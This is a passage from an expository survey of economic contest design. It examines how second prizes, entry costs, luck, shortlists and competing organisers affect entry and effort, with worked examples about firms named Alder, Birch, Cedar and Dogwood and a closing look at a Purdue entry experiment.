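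Fang and colleagues also found that adding contestants discourages each one's effort, though total effort can still rise. With squared costs and one prize, going from three identical contestants to four reduces average effort per contestant from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the total from 1.5 to 1.6. The same paper recommends that companies hold promotion contests within divisions rather than across the whole firm. Zhang, who studies private ability, concludes instead that a single contest with as many contestants as possible is best. Zhang attributes the disagreement mainly to earlier work not letting the organiser choose the best prizes for each contest. An organiser who can make the prizes more equal as contestants are added does not need to split them into smaller contests.

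Aversion to risk or loss can also favour more equal prizes. Moldovanu and Sela conjectured that several prizes would be best if contestants were risk-averse enough. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) studies contestants who feel losses more strongly than gains and an organiser who wants the highest effort in the worst case. Above a certain level of loss aversion, the best prizes become more equal as loss aversion increases.

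### A few levels of ability

Baranski and Goel (2024) consider contests in which ability is private but can take only a limited number of values. This case lies between identical contestants and a continuous range of ability. One prize is still best when the cost of effort is linear or concave. But if an organiser already pays several prizes, making them more unequal may raise or lower effort.

A small example with linear costs shows how this can happen. Four contestants are each either strong or weak, and a strong one produces effort at half the cost of a weak one. The organiser starts with prizes of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, then adds the third prize to the second, so that the top two get 1/2 each. This raises total effort if each contestant's chance of being strong is above one in three, and lowers it if the chance is below that. Total effort rises from 1.22 to 1.31 when the chance is one in two,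 but falls from 1.05 to 1.03 when it is one in five.

A strong contestant can always coast by doing just enough to stay ahead of the weak. When only one in five contestants is strong, coasting earns second place 38% of the time and third place 10%, so moving money from third place to second rewards coasting. When half are strong, coasting earns second and third place equally often. The larger second prize then doesn't make coasting more attractive, and strong contestants compete harder for it. Moving money into first place never causes this problem, and in this example it raises total effort however rare the strong are.

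### When contestants choose their own risk

So far a contestant's result has been the same as its effort. In many competitions contestants also choose how much of a gamble to take. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, use the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the trials to find the best locomotive, and Rocket won. Among the other entries, Cycloped was fairly predictable because it was powered by a horse, while Novelty was a more ambitious design that could have been extremely powerful or failed badly.

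Their contestants are identical, as in Fang and colleagues' model, but each can add to its effort any gamble that leaves its average result unchanged and can't take the result below zero. Winner-take-all then maximises effort whether costs are concave, convex, or switch once from one to the other. With convex costs, it only ties with other prize structures, because they all produce the same effort.

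In a contest without gambles, identical contestants have to vary their effort to stay unpredictable, which raises their average cost of effort when that cost is convex. If they can gamble, they choose a fixed effort and the gamble makes them unpredictable. The argument for equal prizes was that they made effort less erratic, so it doesn't apply when effort is already fixed.

With three contestants and squared costs, a contestant who puts in 1% more effort than its rivals can raise its expected winnings of 1/3 by 1%. In equilibrium this gain must equal the cost of the extra effort, which gives an effort of 0.41 each and a total of 1.22. The total is the same with one prize or two equal prizes, and lower than the 1.50 and 1.67 that the same contestants produce without gambling. However, the best of the three results averages 0.73 with one prize and 0.55 with two, because a single prize encourages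 larger gambles. An organiser who wants one outstanding design should therefore prefer a single prize even when effort is the same.

The tie holds only if larger gambles cost no more than smaller ones. Kim and colleagues note that if larger gambles cost even a little more, equal prizes again produce the most effort when costs are convex. If caution costs money instead, as when a manufacturer pays to reduce errors, winner-take-all becomes strictly better. Either case seems plausible, depending on the industry.

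*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer 2026) combines effort and risk in a single choice. Each contestant picks a range of possible results and their probabilities, and a better range takes more effort. For one class of cost functions, which Whitmeyer describes as quite restrictive, more unequal prizes make results both better on average and riskier. Under a far wider range of assumptions about costs, adding a rival to a winner-take-all contest lowers the results that each contestant aims for.

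## When entering costs money: the marginal entrant and the limits of consolation

When entry is free, even a very weak firm makes a small effort, because its rivals might be weaker still. If it has to pay to enter, its slim chance of winning may not be worth the cost. A second prize can then bring in firms that would otherwise have stayed out, though it can also drive some away.

This example uses the same three firms as before, with private abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and prize money of 1. A prize is again worth its size times the winner's ability. To take part, a firm must now also incur an entry cost, K, measured in the same units as effort. The firms decide at the same time, and none learns how many others have entered.

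### The marginal entrant

If entering is worthwhile for one firm, it is worthwhile for every stronger firm, because a stronger firm could make the same effort and would value its winnings more. Firms therefore enter if their ability is above some cutoff, a₀, and stay out if it is below. A firm exactly at the cutoff is the marginal entrant.

The marginal entrant is the weakest firm that enters, so it always finishes last. A small effort would not change its rank, so it pays the entry cost and makes no effort. It can win a prize only if few other firms enter.

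- With one prize of 1, it wins only if both rivals stay out, which has probability a₀². This is worth a₀ × a₀² to it, so it breaks even when a₀³ = K.
- With two prizes of 1/2, it wins one of them if both rivals stay out or if exactly one enters. The second of these has probability 2a₀(1 − a₀). Its expected winnings are a₀ − a₀²/2, so it breaks even when a₀² − a₀³/2 = K. If only one firm enters, the organiser keeps the other half of the money.

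When K is 0.1, adding a second prize lowers the cutoff from 0.46 to 0.35. This brings in weaker firms and raises the expected number of entrants from 1.6 to 2.0.

Effort follows the same rule as with free entry, except that it starts from zero at the cutoff. With one prize, a firm of ability a puts in 2(a³ − a₀³)/3, which is 2K/3 less than with free entry. With two prizes, it puts in (a² − a₀²)/2 − (a³ − a₀³)/3.

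No firm gains by deviating. With one prize, a firm of ability 0.6 puts in 0.077, wins 36% of the time and makes an average profit of 0.039. Making no extra effort would reduce the profit to 0.029, and copying a firm of ability 0.8 would reduce it to 0.009. If a firm of ability 0.4 entered and made no extra effort, it would win 21.5% of the time. That chance of winning is worth 0.086 to the firm, less than the entry cost of 0.1.

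Splitting the prize cuts total effort from 0.37 to 0.14, not counting the entry cost. The firms that enter only because of the second prize have abilities between 0.35 and 0.46, and they contribute about 0.005 of the 0.14. A firm of ability 0.9 cuts its effort from 0.42 to 0.12.

### How a second prize can reduce entry

The second prize does not always attract more firms. The table shows what happens as the entry cost rises.

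| Entry cost K | Expected entrants, one prize | Expected entrants, two prizes | Total effort, one prize | Total effort, two prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 1.89 | 2.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.96 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

The two cutoffs are equal when a₀ is 2/3, which happens at an entry cost K of 8/27, or about 0.30. At higher costs, the second prize keeps firms out. If K is more than 0.5, nobody enters a contest with two prizes of 1/2, because even the strongest possible firm could not cover its entry cost with half the money.

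When entry is expensive, a marginal entrant often has no rivals. It then takes first prize, so moving money from first place to second hurts it. Moving the money helps it only when exactly one rival has entered. A second prize therefore increases entry if the marginal entrant is more likely to meet one rival than none, and reduces entry if it is more likely to meet none. At the crossing point, each has a probability of 4/9. The crossing point is the same for a second prize of any size, because for each unit of money moved, the marginal entrant loses one unit when it is alone and gains one unit when it has a single rival.

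Three equal prizes would attract even more firms when entry is cheap. Every entrant would be sure of a third of the money, so a firm would enter if a third of its ability exceeded K. With K at 0.1, the cutoff would be 0.3, and 2.1 firms would enter on average. None of them would make any effort, since effort would not change what they won. In this example, three equal prizes attract the most firms if K is below about 0.14, two equal prizes if it is between 0.14 and 0.30, and a single prize if it is higher.

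The organiser can avoid the reversal by promising the whole sum to a lone entrant and splitting it only if at least two firms enter. The marginal entrant's expected winnings are then a₀, and the cutoff is √K, which is always lower than the cutoff for a single prize. With K at 0.4, expected entry would be 1.10 firms, compared with 0.79 for one prize and 0.52 for two fixed prizes. The reversal therefore comes from the money left unpaid when few firms enter, rather than from the second prize itself.

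A single prize can also attract the most entrants when entry is cheap. *Crowdsearch* (2023) reports that Sarne and Lepioshkin (2017) found a model in which winner-take-all produces the highest participation. This must happen, for example, if identical contestants don't know how good their work will be until they enter. Each entrant then has the same chance of every rank, so each expects an equal share of what the organiser pays out. The organiser pays a single prize in full even if only one contestant enters, but keeps some of the money if it is split into fixed prizes and there are fewer entrants than prizes.

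### Is the entry cost worth anything to the organiser?

In the example, one prize produces more total effort than two at every entry cost. Liu and Lu (2019), in *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests with costly entry*, proved a more general result. They added an entry cost to Moldovanu and Sela's model and let the organiser vary the prizes with the number of entrants. Winner-take-all still maximises total effort when the cost of effort is linear or concave, although they had expected that encouraging entry might require more generous lower prizes. They also give examples with convex effort costs in which costly entry changes the best prizes.

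The rule that gives a lone entrant everything illustrates their result. With K at 0.1, it attracts 2.05 firms and produces total effort of 0.16. This is slightly more than two fixed prizes produce, but less than half of what a single prize produces.

*Allocation of Prizes in Contests with Participation Constraints* considers contestants who must meet a minimum level of effort instead of paying an entry cost, and reaches a different conclusion. If the minimum is relatively high, dividing the prize money equally among everyone who takes part produces more total effort and a higher best single effort than winner-take-all.

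The two results are compatible because the minimum effort is part of what the organiser wants. A drawing that only just meets the standard is still useful to the organiser, while a completed registration form is not. Suppose that K in the example is a minimum effort and counts towards the total. The firms face the same choices as before, so the cutoff for a single prize does not change. If the organiser divides the money equally among all entrants, each does only the minimum.

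With a minimum of 0.6, a single prize attracts 0.47 firms on average, and equal sharing attracts 0.70. Equal sharing also raises total effort from 0.34 to 0.42 and the average best single effort from 0.29 to 0.33. With a minimum of 0.1, the single prize produces much more total effort, 0.53 compared with 0.23. Equal sharing produces more total effort when the minimum is above about 0.38, and a higher best single effort when it is above about 0.5.

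Equal sharing works at high minimums because so few firms would otherwise enter. Under a single prize with a minimum of 0.6, no firm enters 60% of the time. One more firm that does only the minimum is then worth more than extra effort from a strong firm that would have entered anyway.

### When entry is the only choice

Some contestants decide only whether to enter. A traveller who already has a good photograph can choose whether to submit it to a competition, but can't improve it by trying harder. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014) study such contests in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*. Their other examples include experts who answer questions online, where a good answer takes no longer to write than a poor one, and performers who always do their best once they enter.

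In their main case, contestants differ in quality but have the same cost of participating. Those above a cutoff quality enter, and the weakest entrant expects to win exactly what it spends. This is the break-even condition from the three-firm example, but without the ability factor, because a prize is now worth the same to everyone. As before, some prizes go unpaid if too few contestants enter.

Contestants can't reduce their effort here, so a prize structure can attract more of them without making anyone try less hard. Ghosh and Kleinberg proved that the best structure gives equal prizes to a certain number of top contestants and nothing to the rest. This structure is best for any organiser who prefers more and better entries, whether they care about the best photograph or the whole collection.

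In the proof, each contestant's chance of taking part is held fixed, and the problem is to find the prizes worth most to the weakest contestant. That contestant's expected winnings are the sum of the prizes, each weighted by the contestant's chance of finishing in that place. The sum is therefore largest when the organiser divides the money equally among the right number of top places. This is why the candidates in the three-firm example were one, two and three equal prizes, and why no unequal split could attract more entrants than the best of those.

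By their condition, two equal prizes attract more contestants than one whenever the prize fund is more than about 2.7 times the cost of participating. The best number of prizes is often much larger than two. If the fund is ten times the cost and there are many potential contestants, a single prize attracts about 2.3 entrants on average. Eight equal prizes attract about 5.6, and the organiser pays out all eight only a fifth of the time. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that the best number is always somewhat below the number of contestants whose costs the fund could cover.

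The result depends on contestants having equal costs. If they differ in cost as well as quality, the best prizes depend on the organiser's aim and on how cost and quality are related. Winner-take-all still guarantees at least a third of the best-entry quality that the ideal contest would achieve, which an organiser who knows little about the contestants might accept.

### Identical contestants and too much entry

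*Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) models equally able contestants who choose both whether to enter and how hard to try, and who randomise over both choices. A small payment to every entrant would attract more of them, and one might expect more entries to produce a better winning entry.

Ghosh and McAfee found that if the organiser's expected payout stays the same, moving money from the winner to any lower place never improves the expected quality of the best entry. Charging a small entry fee and passing it on to the winner does improve that quality. Both results require a condition on costs that linear and exponential costs satisfy.

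Suppose that, in a version of the three-firm example, every firm values the prize at 1 and entry costs 0.1. With one prize, each firm enters 68% of the time, because at that rate a firm that makes no effort is the only entrant just often enough to cover the entry cost. With two prizes of 1/2, each enters 89% of the time. Expected entry rises from 2.05 firms to 2.68.

Identical firms again spend as much as the organiser pays out, so whatever they spend on entry can't go into effort. With one prize, the organiser pays out 0.97 on average, of which 0.21 covers entry costs and 0.76 goes into effort. With two prizes, it pays out 0.98, but entry costs rise to 0.27 and effort falls to 0.72.

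Whether an entry fee or a subsidy raises total quality depends on how costs rise. With linear costs, a winner-take-all contest already attracts too many entrants, so a small fee helps. With exponential costs, a fee helps if the prize budget is small, and a subsidy helps if it is large. Someone with a large budget who wants many decent entries may therefore want consolation prizes, even though they would make the best entry worse.

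All of this assumes that money for lower places comes out of the first prize. Ghosh and McAfee also consider websites that reward contributors with readers' attention. Hiding the second-best answer on such a site doesn't bring the best answer more readers, because they already see it. The site should therefore make every reward but the last as large as it can, which improves both the best answer and the average one. The reward for last place should only be large enough to make the poorest possible contribution worth the effort.

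### When disappointment keeps people out

People can be reluctant to enter a contest even when entry is free. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* gives the example of an academic deciding whether to spend a year trying for a teaching award, knowing that failure will hurt. In the paper's model, contestants are identical and entry is free, but each contestant compares the prize they get with the others they might have got, and getting a worse prize hurts more than getting a better one pleases.

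Suppose the prizes have only two levels, b for last place and b + d for everyone else. A contestant with a chance P of the higher prize values the gamble at

b + [P − θP(1 − P)] × d

where θ measures the strength of loss aversion. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary expected gain, and the second is the expected disappointment. With θ at 2, a 40% chance of €100 and otherwise nothing is worth €40 − €48, or −€8. A contestant with those odds would rather stay out, even though trying costs nothing.

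This can happen only if θ is above 1. Below that level everyone enters, and equal prizes for every place but the last are still best. Above it, the last prize should be positive and grow with loss aversion.

For four contestants, prize money of €100 and θ at 2, the paper's formulas give €32.10 for each of the first three places and €3.60 for last. Each contestant enters 91% of the time. A contestant that enters but makes no effort comes last and receives €3.60 if all three others enter, which happens 75% of the time. Otherwise there are fewer than four entrants, and it receives €32.10. Its expected disappointment exactly offsets its average prize of €10.70. As in the three-firm example, the marginal entrant depends on others staying out.

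If θ rises to 3, the last prize roughly doubles to €7.70, but the entry rate still falls, to 87%. A larger last prize would attract more people, but it would also reduce the difference between the last prize and the others, which is the only reason to make an effort. The paper proves that no equilibrium with full participation produces more effort spending than the best one with partial participation. Loss aversion hurts the organiser even with the best prizes, because contestants spend about €75 on effort in total when θ is 2, compared with €100 when they have no loss aversion.

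The conclusion applies to a manager who does not know how fast the cost of effort rises and plans for the worst case. It also assumes that all contestants are equally able, so those whom disappointment keeps out are no weaker than those who enter. A last prize in this model therefore compensates for a bad gamble rather than for a lack of ability.

### Shortlists

If additional entrants contribute little, an organiser may prefer to turn some away. Liu, Li and colleagues study this in *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026), prompted by a sharp rise in participation on platforms such as Kaggle and Freelancer since generative AI made entries easier to produce. In their model, the organiser observes every registrant's ability, admits a fixed number of the best, and announces the ability of the strongest registrant it rejected. The finalists then compete, with linear costs of effort.

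A single prize maximizes both total effort and the highest individual effort. The size of the shortlist doesn't affect total effort. Finalists know that all their rivals are good, so the strong ones work harder, and this exactly makes up for the missing effort of those who were left out.

To maximise the best single effort, the organiser should usually keep the shortlist as short as possible. When there are many registrants, the expected best effort approaches m/(2m − 1) times the highest possible ability, where m is the number of finalists. This fraction is 0.67 with two finalists, 0.60 with three and 0.53 with ten. It is 0.50 with no shortlist, so admitting only two raises the expected best effort by a third. The gain is smaller when the field is small. In the three-firm example with free entry, rejecting the weakest firm raises the best single effort from 0.33 to 0.35 and leaves total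 effort at 0.50.

The paper gives a counterexample showing that two finalists are not always best in small fields. Choosing finalists also requires the organiser to know who is good. But in numerical tests with fairly noisy estimates of ability, a two-firm shortlist still did better than an open contest, though it sometimes excluded a strong contestant.

The results are less settled if finalists learn only that they have been admitted. According to *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests*, every finalist then works hardest when the organiser admits everyone, whatever the prizes and the cost of effort. But the paper's formula for what finalists believe about each other appears to be wrong.

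Suppose the organiser admits the best two of three firms, and one finalist has ability 0.5. The rejected firm must be weaker than both finalists, which has probability 0.5 if the other finalist has ability 0.9, but only 0.25 if the other finalist has ability 0.25. The first finalist should therefore think a rival of ability 0.9 is twice as likely as one of ability 0.25, but the paper's formula makes it four times as likely. With the corrected beliefs and a single prize of 1, a finalist of ability 0.5 puts in effort of 0.15, compared with 0.08 in an open contest. The shortlist helps here, raising total effort from 0.50 to 0.62.

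*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025), an earlier paper by Liu's group, studies the same situation and strongly favours shortlists. It recommends two finalists to maximise the best single effort, and at most about 32% of a large field to maximise total effort. But it concludes that the best effort of two finalists grows without limit as more contestants register. This can't happen in equilibrium if ability is bounded, because nobody would put in more effort than the whole prize is worth to them. The group's 2026 paper says that earlier shortlist models often cannot guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Its own results avoid this problem because the organiser announces the cutoff.

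### Fewer contestants who search for longer

Limiting the field can also help when contestants search for a good result instead of choosing how much effort to exert. In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) give the example of firms that develop prototypes for a sponsor who rewards the best design. Each attempt costs the same and produces a result of random quality. A firm can stop whenever it likes and submit what it has.

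With no limit on attempts, each firm searches until it gets a result above a certain standard. In equilibrium, the chance that any one attempt meets the standard is Nc/W, where N is the number of firms, c is the cost of an attempt and W is the prize. If the prize is €100 and an attempt costs €1, two firms each hold out for a result in the top 2% and need 50 attempts on average, while ten firms each settle for the top 10% and need ten. Either way, the firms make an average of 100 attempts in total and spend the whole value of the prize.

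The two firms get better results from the same number of attempts because they are more selective. On average, the better of their two submissions beats 99.3% of possible results, while the best of ten submissions beats 99.1%. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that, whatever the distribution of quality, two firms are best for a planner who cares about both the quality of the winning result and the cost of finding it. They note that Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and Che and Gale (2003) also recommended two contestants, but on the grounds that extra rivals weaken the incentives of contestants who differ in ability.

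In this model, the only lower prize that changes contestants' behaviour is a payment for last place. If last place pays nothing, every way of dividing the money among the higher places leads to the same search and the same results as winner-take-all.

The case for two firms depends on unlimited search. If each firm has time for only a few attempts and exceptional results are far better than ordinary ones, a larger field can be better because it makes more attempts in total. Ozdenoren and Erkurt compare this with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded several COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel. They also mention AI laboratories that tune model architectures, but consider them a looser fit for their contest model. A laboratory's earnings depend on how good its result is as well as on whether it beats its rivals, and more than one laboratory can profit.

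## When luck plays a part, and when contestants can compete elsewhere

When the highest effort always wins, Cedar stays out of a contest for one prize because it would seldom beat both Alder and Birch. Luck gives it a better chance. In a lottery contest, a firm that puts in 5% of the total effort wins 5% of the time.

### Who competes in a lottery contest

Suppose the four firms compete for a single prize of €100 in a lottery contest. A unit of effort again costs Alder €1, Birch €1.25, Cedar €2 and Dogwood €4. If a firm puts in e units and all the firms together put in E, its expected profit is 100e/E − ce, where c is its cost per unit. A little more effort raises its chance of winning at the rate (E − e)/E² per unit. The firm therefore adds effort until

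100 × (E − e)/E² = c

For a firm that has put in nothing, e is 0, so its first bit of effort earns 100/E per unit. It competes if its unit cost is lower than that. To find E when k firms are competing, add up the equation for all of them. This gives E = 100(k − 1)/C, where C is the sum of their unit costs. Another firm therefore joins the k firms if

c < C/(k − 1)

With only Alder and Birch competing, C is 2.25 and k − 1 is 1, so a third firm joins if its unit cost is below 2.25. Cedar's is 2, so it joins. The limit for a fourth firm is 4.25/2, or 2.125, and Dogwood's unit cost is 4, so it stays out. Three firms are active, compared with two in the all-pay auction. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved this kind of contest for any number of unequal contestants.

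Without an entry cost, the condition doesn't depend on the size of the single prize, so a larger prize doesn't attract new contestants. If the organiser doubled the prize, the three active firms would double their efforts, and Dogwood would have no more reason to compete than before.

But an entry cost of €1 would keep Cedar out, because it wins one time in 17 and its expected profit is only €0.35. The prize would have to be at least €289 for Cedar to find entry worthwhile at that cost.

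Luck helps weak firms most when there are few competitors. A third firm can join two others if its unit cost is less than twice their average, but an eleventh firm can join ten others only if its unit cost is less than about 11% above their average.

Cedar's entry changes the others' efforts only slightly, raising Alder's from 24.7 units to 24.9 and lowering Birch's from 19.8 to 19.4. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) shows that, in general, an added contestant lowers everyone else's chance of winning and raises total spending, but any one rival may spend more or less.

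### Adding a second prize

A lottery contest can also have several prizes. The organiser draws the winner of the first prize, removes that contestant, and draws the winner of the second from the rest, again with chances in proportion to effort. The table compares one prize of €100 with two of €50.

| Contest | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, one prize | 40 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
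| Lottery contest, one prize | 24.9 | 19.4 | 2.8 | 0 | 47.1 |
| All-pay auction, two prizes | 18.3 | 15.2 | 9.5 | 0 | 43.0 |
| Lottery contest, two prizes | 12.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 30.7 |

Luck has some of the same effect as a consolation prize. Either one alone is enough for Cedar to enter, but Alder and Birch then put in less effort. With both, Dogwood enters too, though it adds less than half a unit and expects a profit of about four cents.

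In the lottery contest, the second prize raises Cedar's expected profit from €0.35 to almost €12, whereas in the all-pay auction Cedar expected to make nothing even with two prizes. If entry cost €5, Cedar would enter the lottery contest only if it offered two prizes. Alder's expected profit falls from €28 to €25 when the second prize is added, though it rose in the all-pay auction.

Splitting the prize reduces effort less when there are many contestants. By Azmat and Möller's formulas, three identical firms whose effort costs €1 per unit together put in 67 units for one prize of €100 and 42 units for two prizes of €50. With ten firms, the totals are 90 and 84 units, respectively. A third prize would discourage effort among the three firms, because it would go to the firm that finished last. Sisak likewise concludes that a first prize always encourages effort, while lower prizes may or may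 not.

### One very strong contestant

In the four-firm example, the second prize reduces total effort. But Szymanski and Valletti (2004), in *Incentive effects of second prizes*, found that a second prize can increase total effort in a contest of three where one contestant is very strong. A second prize can then be the best way to get effort from all three.

In a lottery contest between very unequal contestants, splitting the prize can raise total effort. Suppose Alder faces two firms whose unit costs are 50 times its own. With one prize of €1,000, Alder puts in 19.4 units and wins 98% of the time. Its rivals put in only 0.2 units each, because they have almost no chance. With two prizes of €500, each rival puts in 2.6 units, since at least one of them is certain to win a prize. Alder puts in slightly more, 19.9 units, to be reasonably sure of a prize. Total effort rises from 19.8 units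 to 25.1.

Splitting the prize into two equal prizes raises total effort only if the rivals' costs are more than about 21 times Alder's. If they are ten times as high, the split reduces total effort from 95 units to 79. In the all-pay auction, a split raised total effort by more than half with the same tenfold advantage. Here, luck already gives the weak firms some reason to try, so the second prize adds less.

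Szymanski and Valletti also consider competitive balance, which matters to sports organisers who want uncertain results. In the example with a fiftyfold gap, the second prize reduces Alder's chance of coming first from 98% to 79%. A league might want this closer contest even if total effort fell.

### Two contests instead of two prizes

An organiser could also divide the €100 between two separate contests and let each firm choose one to enter. In *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) study such choices on platforms like Topcoder, where freelancers pick which competitions to enter. They prove that if contestants choose in order of strength, each taking the best option given the choices already made, nobody will later wish they had chosen differently. The proof assumes lottery contests with linear costs, and that each contestant values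 every contest's prize equally.

Suppose there are two lottery contests for €50 each. Alder enters one, and Birch enters the other to avoid Alder. Cedar joins Birch, which is weaker than Alder. Dogwood would have no reason to try against both Birch and Cedar, so it joins Alder. Dogwood wins 20% of the time and expects a profit of €2, compared with the four cents it could expect in a single contest with two prizes.

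Total effort is about 25 units, compared with 31 for two prizes in one contest and 47 for one prize. The separate contests help Dogwood because it faces only one rival, even though that rival is the strongest.

### Organisers who compete for contestants

The other contest often belongs to a different organiser. In Azmat and Möller's main model, two organisers have equal prize funds and each chooses how to divide its own. Identical contestants then decide simultaneously which contest to enter, see how many rivals they have, and choose their effort.

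Azmat and Möller vary the role of luck by raising each contestant's effort to a power, r, before working out its share of the total. If r is 1, this is the ordinary lottery contest. If r is 0, effort makes no difference and every contestant is equally likely to win. As r grows, the contest becomes more like an all-pay auction.

Suppose there are three contestants and two organisers. One organiser offers a single prize of 1, and the other offers two prizes of 1/2. Each unit of effort costs 1. The table gives the model's results.

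| Type of contest | Expected entrants, one prize | Expected entrants, two prizes | Total effort, one prize | Total effort, two prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery contest | 1.45 | 1.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| All-pay auction | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a random draw, a single prize attracts twice as many entrants as a divided fund. Nobody makes any effort, and, as with costly entry, a lone entrant leaves half of a divided fund unclaimed. If both organisers want as many participants as possible, both offer a single prize.

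When effort decides the result, contestants use up most of a prize's value competing for it. In an all-pay auction between identical contestants, each expects to gain only what it would get by making no effort and coming last. A contestant can therefore expect to gain from a single prize only if it has no rivals. With two equal prizes, a contestant with one rival can also expect to gain, since both are sure of a prize.

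Organisers who want participants therefore offer several equal prizes in this case, about half as many as there are potential contestants. With seven contestants, they offer four. Each contestant is equally likely to enter either contest, so a contestant most often faces three rivals, and then everyone gets a prize. A contestant can expect to make about 16% of the fund with four prizes, but less than 2% with a single prize.

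In between, the answer depends on r and the number of contestants. With three contestants, two equal prizes attract more entrants than one if r is above 0.86, so they have a slight advantage in an ordinary lottery contest. The threshold falls to 0.48 with four contestants and 0.12 with seven. With many contestants, consolation prizes can therefore attract more entrants even when effort has only a small effect on who wins.

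Azmat and Möller suggest that this could explain steep pay in investment banking, where luck strongly affects careers and banks compete for graduates. They cite an estimate that top managing directors could earn over 53 times as much as new analysts. That figure doesn't show whether their explanation is right, because steep pay may instead be meant to make people work harder, as is usually argued.

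### Participation and incentives

A second prize affects total effort by changing how hard a given group of contestants tries and how many contestants enter. Azmat and Möller call these the incentive effect and the participation effect.

Suppose both organisers in the three-contestant example run lottery contests with a single prize. Each attracts 1.5 entrants on average and gets total effort of 0.271. If one of them switches to two equal prizes and the number of entrants stays the same, its total effort falls to 0.052. Expected entry then rises to 1.55, but this raises total effort only to 0.058, which is far too little to make up for the weaker incentive.

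Azmat and Möller prove that shifting prize money from second place to first always raises total effort in their model, as long as r is low enough for contestants to settle on fixed efforts. Organisers who want total effort therefore choose a single prize, even though they compete for contestants.

*From monopoly to competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any number of organisers with different prize funds, who can also choose how large a part luck plays. One example is table tennis, where the international federation shortened games from 21 points to 11 in 2000, partly to make results less predictable. The researchers find that when organisers compete, the best choice is usually still the contest that gets the most effort from a fixed group of contestants.

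An organiser that makes its contest easier draws contestants away from other contests. The other contests become less crowded and so more attractive, and the organiser has to leave its own entrants as well off as they would be elsewhere. Because the prize money is fixed, any gain to the contestants reduces the effort the organiser receives.

This argument requires identical contestants and linear costs. Deng and colleagues give examples in which the result fails because contestants have unequal costs or the cost of effort is convex. It can also fail if contestants coordinate on which contest each will enter instead of choosing at random. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports a different result for organisers who want the best single entry. Stouras and colleagues found that such organisers offer several prizes if quality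 depends strongly on effort, and a single prize if it doesn't.

In both models, every contestant enters one contest or another, so an organiser can gain participants only at a rival's expense. If both organisers in Azmat and Möller's model add the same second prize, participation in each contest does not change. Neither model explains how consolation prizes could attract people who would otherwise not compete at all.

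### Why steep prizes attract the able

Azmat and Möller also consider contestants who differ in ability. Three contestants choose between an all-pay auction with one prize and another with two equal prizes. Each is equally likely to be able or less able, and they learn one another's ability only after entering. In equilibrium, an able contestant chooses the single prize 61% of the time and a less able one only 23% of the time.

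A less able contestant makes a profit only if there are at least as many prizes as entrants. An able contestant can also profit when all its rivals are less able, and this advantage is worth twice as much when the prize is twice as large. As a result, 72% of entrants to the single-prize contest are able, compared with 34% in the two-prize contest. The two-prize contest attracts more people, but most of the additional entrants are less able. These percentages don't depend on how large the difference in ability is.

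Deng and Li find a sharper division when ability is private and can take any value. The contests are again all-pay auctions, and contestants still don't know one another's ability when they choose their effort. As in a single contest with private ability, each contestant outranks all weaker ones, so it can ignore them when working out its chances. It chooses the contest where it expects to win the most prize money, even though effort reduces its payoff.

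Their rule gives exact results for three contestants and the same two prize structures. The most able 29% always choose the single prize. Almost all contestants just below that level choose the two prizes, because they have a good chance of coming second. The least able choose the single prize about a third of the time because, like the marginal entrant, they depend on others staying away, and a single prize pays more to a lone entrant. Second prizes therefore appeal most to contestants of middling ability rather than to the weakest.

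Deng and Li show that a single prize is best for an organiser who cares about effort, whatever the other organisers do. This holds for total effort, the highest individual effort, and the combined effort of the top few contestants, assuming linear costs. Unlike the results of Deng and colleagues, it doesn't require contestants to be identical, but it covers only all-pay auctions.

An organiser who wants as many participants as possible above some level of ability should offer either a single prize or several equal ones. In the three-contestant example, two competing organisers would each offer two equal prizes if they count everyone, but a single prize if they count only the most able half of contestants. By Deng and Li's condition, they switch from one structure to the other when they count about the top two-thirds of contestants.

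## What experiments and real competitions show

In most of the models, prizes for lower ranks can attract more contestants, the newcomers tend to be less able, and total effort usually falls. Testing these predictions requires people who are free to stay out. In many contest experiments, everyone has to take part, and the closest anyone can come to staying out is to make no effort.

### Who enters when losers get something

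In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) let students at Purdue University choose whether to compete. The students added up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. They could either take $0.40 for each correct answer or compete against three rivals for $20. In half the rounds, the $20 went to whoever had the most correct answers. In the other half, it was divided in proportion to each contestant's share of the group's correct answers, so someone who gave a quarter of them received $5.

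A proportional contest pays contestants by score instead of rank, so it has no second prize as such. But it pays people who finish behind the winner, and only if they compete, so it is useful evidence on who enters.

The 69 students each made six choices, three for each type of contest. Their rivals were students from earlier sessions whose scores the researchers had kept. Before choosing, each student saw how many problems the three rivals had solved when paid a piece rate.

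| Rivals | Entered, single prize | Entered, proportional prize |
|---|---|---|
| A group with one "superstar" | 7% | 51% |
| A generally stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

In this experiment, sharing the prize mattered most when one rival was far ahead of everyone else. It significantly increased entry among weaker students, whose piece-rate scores were below their group's average, but had no significant effect on entry among those above the average. Attitudes to risk, measured with a series of lottery choices, had no significant effect on entry.

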